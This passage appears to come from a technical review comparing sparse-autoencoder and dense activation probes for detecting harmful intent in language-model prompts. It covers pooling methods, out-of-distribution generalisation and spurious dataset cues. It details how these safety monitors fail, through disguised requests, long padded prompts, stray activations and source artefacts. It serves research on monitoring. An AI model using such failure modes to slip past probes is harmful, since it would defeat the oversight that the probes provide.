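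The full-stop shortcut comes from reading only the last token. Nearly every text of more than a sentence has a full stop somewhere, so a max-pooled punctuation latent would be active in both classes and do little to help the probe separate them. Pooling would probably remove this shortcut, but it also exposes the probe to patterns anywhere in the text, which a last-token probe can miss.

In one case, having few latents did protect a probe from bad training data. The grammar task uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. One latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of its supposed mistakes were sentences that are in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the CoLA label for about 25% of them.

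They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. The single latent did best on the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, followed by a probe with 128 latents and then the dense probe. A classifier with only one input can't easily learn the errors in its training labels. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences. The researchers could also find mislabelled sentences with logistic regression, by examining the cases where it disagreed most confidently with the labels.

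### Max-pooled probes on familiar text

Kantamneni and colleagues examined pooling as a possible reason they had not reproduced the slight advantage for latents that Bricken and colleagues reported. Bricken and colleagues might have compared max-pooled latents with a weak baseline. Alternatively, their biological-weapons data might by chance resemble the few tasks where SAE probes win, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this without access to the data.

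That baseline was a dense probe on max-pooled activations. An example with two dimensions shows why it is weak. Suppose a concept is present when the first dimension is larger than the second, so a dense probe should compute $x_1 - x_2$. One text has the token activations $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and its first token scores 3, which clearly indicates the concept. Another text has $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$, which both score zero. Max-pooling turns both texts into $(3, 3)$, so no classifier can tell them apart. The 0 in the first text's first token was part of the evidence, and max-pooling replaced it with the 3 from the second token.

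If the SAE has a latent for the concept, that latent doesn't have this problem. Its value on each token would be $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, which has a maximum of 3 in the first text and 0 in the second. The SAE combines the dimensions before pooling, while the dense baseline combines them afterwards. Max-pooled latents can therefore beat max-pooled activations simply because max-pooling suits latents better.

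Kantamneni and colleagues say that max-pooling activations works poorly, but their task-by-task results do not appear to include a probe on max-pooled activations. Tillman and Mossing's results on GPT-4o are better evidence for the claim.

The researchers trained dense probes with attention pooling as a stronger baseline. The SAE probes used 128 latents, and all test text came from the training distribution.

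| SAE probe | Dense probe it had to beat | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token | Last-token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last-token | 19.6% |
| Last-token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last-token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60 random datasets in this experiment, but they list results for only 46. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 and don't correspond to whole numbers out of 60. So the much-quoted rise from 2.2% to 19.6% means an increase from one dataset to nine, and stronger baselines reduced the number to four.

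Most of the apparent advantage of max-pooled SAE probes therefore came from comparing a probe that uses the whole text with one that uses only the end. But in the last comparison, the dense probe differs from the SAE probe in both its input and its pooling. The researchers did not train an attention-pooled SAE probe, which would have shown how much of the remaining difference is due to the SAE.

The results for single tasks also show that pooling latents does not always help, even on familiar text. The table gives the AUC for five of these tasks, using an SAE with an L0 of 408. The researchers tried pooling by average and by maximum, and the pooled column shows the better of the two results.

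| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet happy? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is the text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is the place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is a solution to a practical problem correct? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Does one sentence neither imply nor contradict another? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

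Pooling made SAE probes better at recognising happy tweets and hate speech, where a few words anywhere in the text can determine the label. It made them worse on the last two tasks, where the label depends on how two parts of the text relate. Pooling discards that relation, so two sentences that agree can give similar pooled activations to two that don't. The language model can compare the sentences by the time it processes the last token, and a last-token probe can use the result.

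This weakness is unrelated to whether the text is unfamiliar. A max-pooled SAE probe that does badly on a new source may have been unsuited to the question from the start, and a low score on out-of-distribution text alone is not enough to show this.

The researchers also tried binarising the latents, which had apparently worked for Gallifant and colleagues. After max-pooling, they set every latent above 1 to 1 and every other latent to 0, and the probes did worse. Binarising limits the effect of a single stray activation, but it also removes the difference between weak and strong activations. On familiar text, losing that information evidently mattered more. This might not hold on unfamiliar text, where stray activations could be more common, but this experiment did not test unfamiliar text either.

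## What did Smith and colleagues find in 2025?

Smith and colleagues tested dense and SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts and found that the SAE probes generalised less well. Max-pooling did slightly better than reading a single token, so the study is not evidence against pooling.

The researchers are on a DeepMind team that tries to explain how language models work internally. They had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether it was worthwhile. They reasoned that SAEs should already help with some practical task that one can describe without mentioning interpretability, if they were ever going to serve ambitious purposes. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts.

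### Training and test prompts

The probes had to recognise harmful requests whether or not the model would refuse them, so a prompt that got round the model's safety training still counted as harmful.

The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test. The OOD prompts differed from the others in several ways:

| | Training and validation | OOD test |
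|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Disguises for harmful requests | Four | Two others |
| Harmless tasks on harmful-looking text | Counting its words; ignoring it as one item in a list | Repeating it in capitals; finding synonyms for its key words |

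The harmless tasks make the problem much harder. A request to count the words in a dangerous question contains the same alarming vocabulary as the question, so a probe that only detects dangerous topics will flag both. When disguises varied in strength, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training set, which made the OOD test even harder.

The test has 3,850 prompts, so chance differences between them should have little effect on the results. If the classes are about equal in size, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of roughly 0.004. But the test includes only two new disguises and two new harmless tasks, so it is weaker evidence of how well a probe would perform on another disguise or harmless task.

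### Results by type of probe

The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, where the researchers got the most reliable results. Dense probes had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts. On the out-of-distribution prompts, their AUC was about 0.999, which means they ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand.

Single latents did worse. According to the post's summary, they could not even fit the training set. But according to the body of the post, after the SAE was trained further on chat data, the best single latent came close to the dense probe on OOD prompts in some cases.

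The k-sparse probes used between 2 and 50 latents, and according to the summary, they needed about 20 to fit the training set. They were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the dense probes on out-of-distribution prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite for good SAEs.

The post is inconsistent about how far the sparse autoencoder probes fell behind dense probes on OOD text. Its summary calls their performance "distinctly worse", but the body says that probes with five or more latents largely close the gap, "although generally a small gap remains". Both descriptions can be fair, because the dense probe made almost no errors. For example, a k-sparse probe with an OOD AUC of 0.97 would be only 0.029 below the dense probe, but it would misorder 30 pairs in a thousand instead of one.

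Differences of this size can matter in practice. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared ways of fitting a dense harm detector on 12 small language models. Two of the methods had average AUCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, one caught 80% of the harmful prompts and the other 71%.

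The method of choosing latents probably doesn't explain the gap, since Smith and colleagues tried two methods and got similar results. One picked the latents whose averages differed most between the classes, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. The other trained a classifier with an L1 penalty, adjusted to leave about $k$ latents, then retrained it on those latents without the penalty.

### Max-pooling against one fixed token

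Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling across a prompt's tokens generally worked best. Probing at the marker that closes the user's turn, five tokens before the model's reply begins, worked about as well. Bricken and colleagues had found that pooling helped much more on their synthetic prompts.

Smith and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the model gathers information about whether the prompt is harmful at the end-of-turn marker. If so, pooling adds little. The marker also has the advantage of being the same token in every prompt, so any difference in its activation must come from the preceding text. By contrast, the last token of a bare text might be a full stop in one case and a name in another.

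Llorente-Saguer's results support this explanation, although they come from dense detectors on four chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts the detectors caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

| What the detector read | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Last token of the bare prompt | 69% |
| Maximum over the bare prompt | 81% |
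| Last token of the prompt in chat format | 91% |

Max-pooled probes beat probes on the last token of a bare prompt, but not probes on the last token in chat format, where that token comes after the user's text. Whether pooling helps may therefore depend on which single token researchers compare it with.

Two probes can score similarly while relying on different evidence. Llorente-Saguer also compared max-pooling with last-token reading on prompts in chat format. The two methods produced directions about 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other method's activations, with an AUC of at least 0.90. But probes that use such different aspects of an activation might fail on different prompts.

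Smith and colleagues did not see the reversal that Bricken and colleagues saw on human prompts, where last-token reading beat max-pooling. But they don't give separate OOD scores for the two methods or state which one they used for each main result. The k-sparse probes that did worse on OOD prompts may have used max-pooling, since Smith and colleagues preferred it. If so, the study compares max-pooled SAE probes with dense probes on OOD text, which Kantamneni and colleagues did not do.

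The prompts may also have been too short to reveal a problem with pooling, because a maximum over a few hundred tokens is less likely to pick up a stray activation than a maximum over a long document. The researchers avoided long disguises because these slowed the experiments.

### Cleaning the data with an SAE

Before the final experiments, the researchers used an SAE to look for spurious correlations in their training data. They inspected the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, as all the harmful prompts were instructions. Other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, also revealed which dataset a prompt came from. The researchers removed these differences and trained both the dense and the SAE probes on the cleaned data.

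The dense probes that outperformed the SAE probes had thus benefited from an SAE. Without the cleaning, they would presumably have learned the same spurious correlations and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. They think that, given more time, they could plausibly have found the problems without an SAE, as Kantamneni and colleagues had. But they doubt they would have noticed the question marks if they had worked only with dense probes.

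These collections are prone to problems like this. In Llorente-Saguer's copies of the data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation told the two sets apart with an AUC above 0.99.

Dense probes do not always generalise as well as they did here. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained dense last-token probes on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but they classified at most 31% of HarmBench prompts as harmful, and in one case none. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as malicious.

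Part of this collapse could be a shift in scores relative to a fixed threshold, which would not affect AUC. But Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also found a large loss in AUC. Fomin assembled 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts and held out each in turn, so the probe was always tested on a collection it had not been trained on. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC of dense last-token probes fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out collections.

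Smith and colleagues' dense probes may have done so much better because of their training data. It included disguised harmful requests and harmless tasks on harmful-looting text, which penalise a probe for relying on vocabulary or sentence structure, and the researchers had removed the formatting clues they knew about. The near-perfect score is therefore a poor guide to dense probes in general. The ranking of the two kinds of probe may be more reliable, because SAE probes also did worse than dense ones in Fomin's test, with an AUC of 0.838, although they read an earlier layer.

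### Probes on reconstructed activations

A k-sparse probe can fail because it uses too few latents or because the SAE has lost information needed for the task. Smith and colleagues examined the second possibility by training dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions $\hat{x}$ and comparing them with dense probes on the original activations $x$.

Such a probe has no limit on the number of latents. With $\hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$, its score at any one token is

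$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (D^{\top}w)\cdot z + (w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b)$$

This is a weighted sum of all the latents, so every active latent can contribute. What the probe cannot use is the reconstruction error.

The table shows how far the reconstruction probes fell below the dense probes:

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
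| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The metric is presumably AUC, as in the other results, though the post doesn't name it. If so, the reconstruction probes had OOD AUCs of about 0.951 and 0.960, which means they misordered four or five pairs in a hundred, compared with one in a thousand for the dense probe. As with the k-sparse probes, the post describes the difference in two ways. Its summary calls the reconstruction probes "significantly worse" on OOD prompts, while its body calls them "slightly worse" in general.

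The post doesn't state which token position these probes read either. If they read the end-of-turn marker, pooling played no part in the result. If they used max-pooling, both probes in each comparison presumably did, so the difference between them still comes from replacing activations with reconstructions. In either case, the SAE can reduce generalisation for reasons other than pooling or a limit on the number of latents.

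The SAE lost almost nothing on familiar prompts and much more on unfamiliar ones, which can happen when several patterns predict the training labels equally well. Suppose an activation contains two signals, A and B, which are both +1 for every harmful training prompt and −1 for every harmless one. The SAE reproduces A and omits B. A probe on A alone is perfect on the training data, and so is a dense probe that adds A and B. Now suppose that on OOD prompts A becomes random while B remains correct. The probe on A drops to an AUC of 0.5. The dense probe scores harmful prompts 2 or 0 and harmless ones 0 or −2, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

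Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. Their result fits this but doesn't quite prove it. The reconstruction might still contain B in a weaker form, so that a probe with a penalty on large weights relies mostly on A. Researchers could tell these cases apart by training a new probe on reconstructions of some of the OOD prompts and testing it on the rest. If it matched a dense probe trained in the same way, the information would still be in the reconstruction, and the original probe would have learned to use the wrong part of it.

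### Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data

The researchers suspected that their SAEs were badly suited to the task. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which includes SAEs for layer 20 of the chat model with widths of about 16,000 and 131,000. These were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. An SAE trained this way might lack latents for things that mainly occur in conversations.

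Earlier work gave them good reason to think so. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs of the same size on a small chat model, one on web text and the other on real conversations. They tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single latent from the chat-trained SAE reconstructed it better than 32 latents from the web-trained SAE.

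Kissane and colleagues also examined the latent closest to the refusal direction in each SAE. The latent from the web-text SAE often activated on harmful words themselves, such as "bomb", whereas the one from the chat-trained SAE activated mostly at the end of harmful requests. They suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions, so an SAE with limited width gains little from learning a latent for them. This distinction matters for Smith and colleagues' test because its harmless prompts also contain harmful words.

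Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was easier. Single latents improved considerably, and k-sparse probes generally improved too, especially for SAEs with a low L0. Neither approach made SAE probes perform as well as dense ones.

According to the post's summary, fine-tuning "only closes about half the gap" to dense probes. For the reconstruction probes, the gap shrank by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. The figure of one half may refer to the probes on selected latents, whose scores the post gives only as graphs.

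Variations on the fine-tuning made no clear difference. Smith and colleagues tried resetting some latents at random, so that they could learn new concepts, and adding the prompts from the probe's training set to the SAE's training data. A similar step had helped Bricken and colleagues' latent probes on most test sets. Smith and colleagues found it curious that so many changes had so little effect, and suggested that their experiment might have been too noisy to show the differences.

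### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons why sparse SAE probes generalised worse than dense ones, and guess that several apply at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would produce poor sparse probes. For example, the boundary might depend on the labellers' values, though the researchers note that this would make the success of dense probes surprising. The reconstruction test suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because the probes in that test could combine all the latents and still did worse on OOD prompts.

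A commenter on the post made the related argument that the model's own concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmarks' definition. An SAE could correctly find the model's concept, and a probe on that latent would still make errors wherever the two differ. A dense probe can fit the benchmark's definition directly because it learns from the labels. This would explain a weak result for one latent or a few better than it explains the loss on reconstructions, since a reconstruction probe also learns from the labels and can adjust its direction to fit them.

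The relevant concepts may also be simple, but the SAE may not have learned them cleanly. Single latents improved a lot after chat fine-tuning, which suggests this was at least partly true of the original SAEs. Some of the necessary directions may instead be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents. The loss on reconstructions is the most direct evidence for this, and most of that loss remained after fine-tuning.

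Finally, the SAE may represent spurious correlations just as well as the true signal. Smith and colleagues point out that they had in effect already removed the suspicious latents by cleaning the data, but cleaning only removes the patterns that people notice. Fomin looked for others by comparing each latent's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one collection was missing from the training data. If a weight of 2 falls to 0.2 without a certain collection, the latent was probably identifying that collection. Between 28% and 44% of the most important latents depended on particular collections in this way.

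Finding such latents does not show that they cause the loss. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes the earlier study as showing that these shortcuts do not causally account for the gap between familiar and held-out collections. Kantamneni and colleagues had also gained little by pruning irrelevant latents.

Better training could fix blurred or missing latents, but would not help if harmful intent is not a combination of a few concepts. Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, argued in reply to Marks that the result counts against SAEs in either case. He would have been satisfied with SAE probes slightly worse than dense ones, but took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

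The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because other attempts to use SAEs had failed. It did not abandon SAEs, and Google DeepMind (2025) later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for newer models that includes tools for their chat versions. Its SAEs use Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had identified as a promising fix for some flaws in earlier SAEs.

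## How could max-pooling itself harm generalisation?

Smith and colleagues' results count against the autoencoder more than against pooling. The main evidence against pooling is still Bricken and colleagues' human test set, where last-token probes beat max-pooled ones. Several properties of the maximum could explain this. Each would cause errors on a different kind of text, so the explanations can be tested, but the closest measurements mostly come from dense probes.

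### Longer texts activate more latents

Suppose that a latent is active on any one token with probability $p$, whatever happens on the other tokens. It stays inactive throughout a text of $T$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^T$, so the probability that its maximum is above zero is

$$P(m_j > 0) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

If a feature fires on each token independently with probability $p$, the chance that max-pooling picks up at least one firing in $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, this is 4.9% in a text of 50 tokens and 63% in a text of 1,000, even if the two texts differ only in length. *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* (Boureau, Ponce and LeCun, 2010) derives the same formula for image classifiers, which pool over patches of an image instead of tokens. By contrast, an average has the same expected value at any length and becomes more stable as the text gets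 longer.

Extra length can also help a max-pooled probe. Suppose that a latent is active on 1% of the tokens in harmful texts and 0.1% of those in harmless texts, and that only its presence matters:

| Tokens in every text | Harmful texts with the latent active | Harmless texts with the latent active | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.54 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.67 |
| 250 | 91.9% | 22.1% | 0.85 |
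| 1,000 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.50 |

The latent is most useful in texts of about 255 tokens. At 5,000 tokens it is useless, because almost every text activates it somewhere. Boureau and colleagues proved that the gap between the classes always rises and then falls as texts get longer. The useful range of lengths grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, which is why they concluded that max-pooling suits rare features. If so, max-pooling should work on longer texts when the SAE has a wide dictionary, because each latent activates more rarely.

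Max-pooling does more damage when harmful and harmless texts differ in length. If the harmful texts have 50 tokens and the harmless ones 1,000, the latent is active in 39.5% of the harmful texts and 63.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC is then 0.38, worse than chance, although it is active ten times as often per token in harmful text.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent. Boureau and colleagues called this assumption clearly false for neighbouring parts of an image, and it is also false for text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures how long latents stay active in episodes that can last several tokens, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a latent's past activity mostly continues to contribute in the same direction on later tokens. A latent that is active in episodes has fewer separate chances to appear in a text. If the latent with $p = 0.001$ is always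 active for five tokens in a row, the probability of finding it in a 1,000-token text drops from 63% to about 18%. Topics can have an even stronger effect. A latent that is active on 10% of the tokens in 1% of texts, and nowhere else, also has an average $p$ of 0.001, but it never appears in more than 1% of texts, however long they are.

Not all latents cluster so strongly. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), latents for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions across a context. The formula therefore probably overstates the effect of length, by an amount that varies between latents.

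Kramár and colleagues made the closest measurement of how accuracy varies with length. They trained dense probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code, which made the harmless ones more than 900,000 tokens long on average. The requests in the long harmless prompts came from the same collection as those in the short ones.

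| How the dense probe combines tokens | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the token scores | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention pooling | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Maximum of a moving average of the scores | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
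| MultiMax with 20 directions | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |

The probes based on a maximum flagged many more harmless prompts when the prompts were long, while probes that averaged missed nearly all the attacks. The length explanation predicts this pattern. MultiMax is the closest of these probes to a max-pooled SAE probe because it sums the maxima of several learned directions.

The 82% figure needs some caution because MultiMax probes varied a lot between training runs, and the added code changed the content of the prompts as well as their length. Kramár and colleagues also set each probe's threshold on data without long prompts, so some of the false alarms may come from a general rise in scores that a new threshold would correct. The prompts were also hundreds of times longer than those in the SAE studies. Length could explain Bricken and colleagues' result on the human set only if the human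 and synthetic prompts differed in length, and they do not report whether this was so.

Maxima may also rise with length because activations themselves grow. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal information in messages to an AI agent. The developers cut the text into pieces of at most 128 tokens, partly because the size of activations increases with context length and probes can generalise badly if nothing controls for this. Their probes classify each token separately, without pooling. They suggest this as one of several possible reasons why their SAE probes generalised better than their dense ones, in contrast to the earlier studies. (They describe the SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues as max-pooled, but the ones tested on unfamiliar text read only the last token.)

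### More latents to overfit

Max-pooling also gives the classifier many more active latents per text. Take an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, and suppose that all latents are equally likely to be active. Then $p$ is 100/16,384, or about 0.0061, and the expected number of latents that are active at least once in 100 tokens is

$$16{,}384 \times \left[\,1 - (1 - 0.0061)^{100}\,\right] \approx 7{,}500$$

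That is 75 times as many as on a single token. In a dictionary of a million latents with the same L0, the ratio would be almost exactly 100, which matches Bricken and colleagues' rough estimate.

Real latents differ greatly in how often they are active. Smith and colleagues note that the usual L0 penalty controls only the average frequency, so an SAE can have a few very common latents and many rare ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and nearly every text of 100 tokens will activate each of them. Suppose that 200 latents are each active on a quarter of all tokens. They account for 50 of the 100 active latents per token, and the other 16,184 share the rest. About 4,500 different latents are then active at least once in 100 tokens, compared with 7,500 if all latents were equally common. Any inequality lowers this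 count, as do episodes, but it is still many times larger than the count for one token.

With so many active latents, some will match the labels by chance. Suppose a probe is trained on ten harmful and ten harmless texts, and none of the latents is related to harm. After pooling over 100 tokens, each latent is active in about 46% of texts. The chance that a latent is active in at least nine texts of one class and at most one of the other is about 1 in 4,600, so three or four of 16,384 latents should do so by chance. For last-token probes, where each latent is active in 0.6% of texts, the expected number is practically zero.

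These accidental correlations disappear with more data. With 100 texts per class, the chance that an irrelevant latent is active in at least 90 texts of one class and at most 10 of the other is negligible. However, more data from the same source does not remove patterns specific to that source, and pooling exposes the probe to more of them.

L1 regularisation removes some of the accidental predictors. If $m_{ij}$ is the maximum of latent $j$ in text $i$, $y_i$ is the label (0 or 1) and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe currently gives, the penalty keeps the latent's weight at zero as long as

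$$\left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)\, m_{ij}\right| \le \lambda$$

The left side measures how well the latent would correct the probe's remaining errors. A weak coincidence stays below $\lambda$, but a strong pattern in the source exceeds it, as the academic-formatting latent did.

A small $k$ limits how many latents enter the probe, but they are still chosen from the whole dictionary. In the example with 20 training texts, a probe with $k = 16$ would probably include the three or four lucky latents.

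In theory, a small $k$ should still help. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves that a classifier depending on few features will generalise if the training and test distributions overlap enough on the features it uses and on those that are actually relevant, however much they differ on the others. A probe that uses fewer latents is therefore exposed to fewer shifts. But with max-pooling, a change in text length alters the maximum of almost every latent, so even a probe with one latent may not meet the overlap condition. A change in length alone reduced the AUC of the latent in the first table from 0.85 to 0.50.

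Accidental matches are unlikely to explain the human-set result, because the max-pooled probes did well on new synthetic prompts. Source patterns could explain it. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling did no worse than reading a fixed token on their cleaned data, which fits this explanation. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### One stray activation can change the answer

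Consider a probe for requests to steal accounts, with one latent for passwords and one for theft:

$$s = 1 \cdot m_{\text{password}} + 2 \cdot m_{\text{theft}} - 4$$

A user writes 500 tokens about a forgotten password. The password latent reaches 1 and the theft latent stays at zero, so the score is −3 and the probability of harm is about 5%. If the theft latent instead reaches 3 on a single token, perhaps because the user mentions stealing a few minutes to write the message, the score rises to 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 and the probability to 95%.

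A mean-pooled probe would barely react to the stray activation. It would need a larger weight on the theft latent, because averages are smaller than maxima. If this latent has a value of 3 on 5% of the tokens in typical harmful requests, it averages 0.15, and a weight of 40 would add the same 6 points for those requests. The stray activation averages 3/500, or 0.006, so it would add only 0.24 points and raise the probability from 5% to 6%. A last-token probe would make the mistake only if the stray activation fell on the last token or the model carried the misreading forward to the last token.

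Stray activations are more likely in longer texts. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, a 100-token text has a 1% chance of containing at least one error and a 10,000-token text has a 63% chance, again assuming that errors are independent. This predicts that a few isolated tokens cause most of the extra false alarms in long texts.

Kramár and colleagues trained dense probes with 20 directions and combined the tokens in two ways at test time. When they took the highest value of any single token along each direction, the probes flagged 6.5% of the long harmless prompts and missed none of the long attacks. When they averaged over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum, the probes flagged 1.0% of the harmless prompts but missed 5.2% of the attacks. Isolated peaks therefore seem to have caused most of the false alarms, but also some of the correct detections.

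A direct test for SAE probes would be to delete the token where each latent reaches its maximum and measure how often the probe's prediction changes. If a true signal is usually spread over several tokens, the latent's second-highest value should be nearly as large as its highest.

### Order, count and co-occurrence

Max-pooling discards information about where in the text each latent was active. For example, if latents responded only to individual words, "Mix the two chemicals. Don't tell anyone" and "Don't mix the two chemicals. Tell everyone" would have nearly identical pooled vectors, because both would activate the latents for mixing, chemicals, telling and negation. Similarly, the pooled vector of a news report that quotes a threat could resemble that of an actual threat.

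In practice, latents also respond to context, so the activation on "mix" can reflect the "don't" before it. An SAE may also have one latent for warnings and another for requests. A pooled probe would need a latent like the one for harmful requests in Kissane and colleagues' chat-trained SAE. How much information max-pooling loses therefore depends on whether the SAE has latents for the text's whole meaning or only for parts of it.

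If this explanation is right, a max-pooled probe will work well when dangerous vocabulary and dangerous requests appear together, but will wrongly flag harmless texts that quote, forbid or discuss the same things. Smith and colleagues included harmless tasks of this kind in their test set but don't give a separate score for them. Max-pooling held up well overall, so losing token order probably didn't hurt it much there. A probe trained without similar examples might do much worse.

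Max-pooling also ignores repetition, so a passing reference to explosives can produce the same value as twenty paragraphs about them. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that max-pooled SAE latents did consistently but only slightly worse than summed ones in document search. The paper's explanation is that a sum keeps the evidence from repeated weaker activations. However, search is a different task from classifying unfamiliar text, and a sum has the problem that it grows with the length of the text.

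Finally, the classifier cannot tell whether two latents were active together. Suppose that a probe should flag a text only if two latents appear, and that each is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the other:

| Length of text | Both latents active somewhere | Both active on the same token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.24% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 tokens | 40% | 0.1% |

A max-pooled probe responds to the events in the first column of percentages. Finding both latents in a short training text is rare enough to be good evidence that they are related, but long texts often contain both by coincidence.

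### How score pooling differs

Max-pooling the token scores responds to the second column instead, because a single token has to supply all the evidence. It should therefore produce fewer false combinations in long texts, but miss more cases where the real evidence is spread across several tokens.

Text length also affects a classifier that scores each token and flags a text if any score exceeds a threshold. If it wrongly scores one token in 10,000 above the threshold, it will flag 63% of harmless texts with 10,000 tokens. The moving-average probe of Kramár and colleagues, which pools scores, also flagged far more of the long harmless prompts than of the short ones. With max-pooled latents, though, several latents can each peak by chance on a different token, and the classifier adds these peaks together. Latents with negative weights can offset part of the resulting increase in the text's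 score.

The two methods also respond differently to text added at the end of a prompt. In these models a token cannot affect the activations of earlier tokens, so added text can raise the highest token score but never lower it. Under max-pooling, added text can lower the score by activating latents with negative weights. The academic-formatting suffixes that Bricken and colleagues attached to harmful prompts activated such a latent, and they should not have lowered the score of a probe that takes the maximum of its token scores.

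One of the probes of McKenzie and colleagues averages the scores within each window before taking the maximum, which protects against stray activations. In the password example, the token with the stray theft activation scores 6 − 4 = 2, which is enough on its own to trigger a false alarm. If the nine tokens around it score −4 each, the window's average is −3.4, which is too low to trigger one.

### The case for max-pooling

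Evidence of harm is often brief, and a maximum preserves it. Fujikawa and Sato analysed how this affects training. When a probe averages over $T$ tokens and only $s$ of them are informative, the uninformative tokens dilute the learning signal. They proved that the squared size of the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the weights, is larger for max-pooling by a factor of at least the order of

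$$\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2$$

With five informative tokens out of 500, the factor is about 10,000. The proof assumes that the relevant features are exactly zero on all other tokens, which is close to how SAE latents behave. It compares the two methods at the same weights and does not show that max-pooling trains faster overall or generalises better.

Their experiments on false statements in model output support the argument. In short answers, which averaged 6 to 35 tokens, taking the maximum of learned features beat taking their mean for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Taking the maximum also did best in longer answers. When they raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, two models' answers became about four times as long, and the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 0.081 to 0.121 in AUC for one model and from 0.028 to 0.046 for the other. The third model's answers only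 doubled in length, and the lead shrank slightly, from 0.013 to 0.010.

Fujikawa and Sato warn against attributing these changes to length alone, because the prompts and the share of false answers also changed. At the higher limit, the first two models had only 69 and 35 false answers to train on. The training and test answers also had the same length limit, so the experiment shows that max-pooling can work on long text, but not that a probe trained on short text will work on long text.

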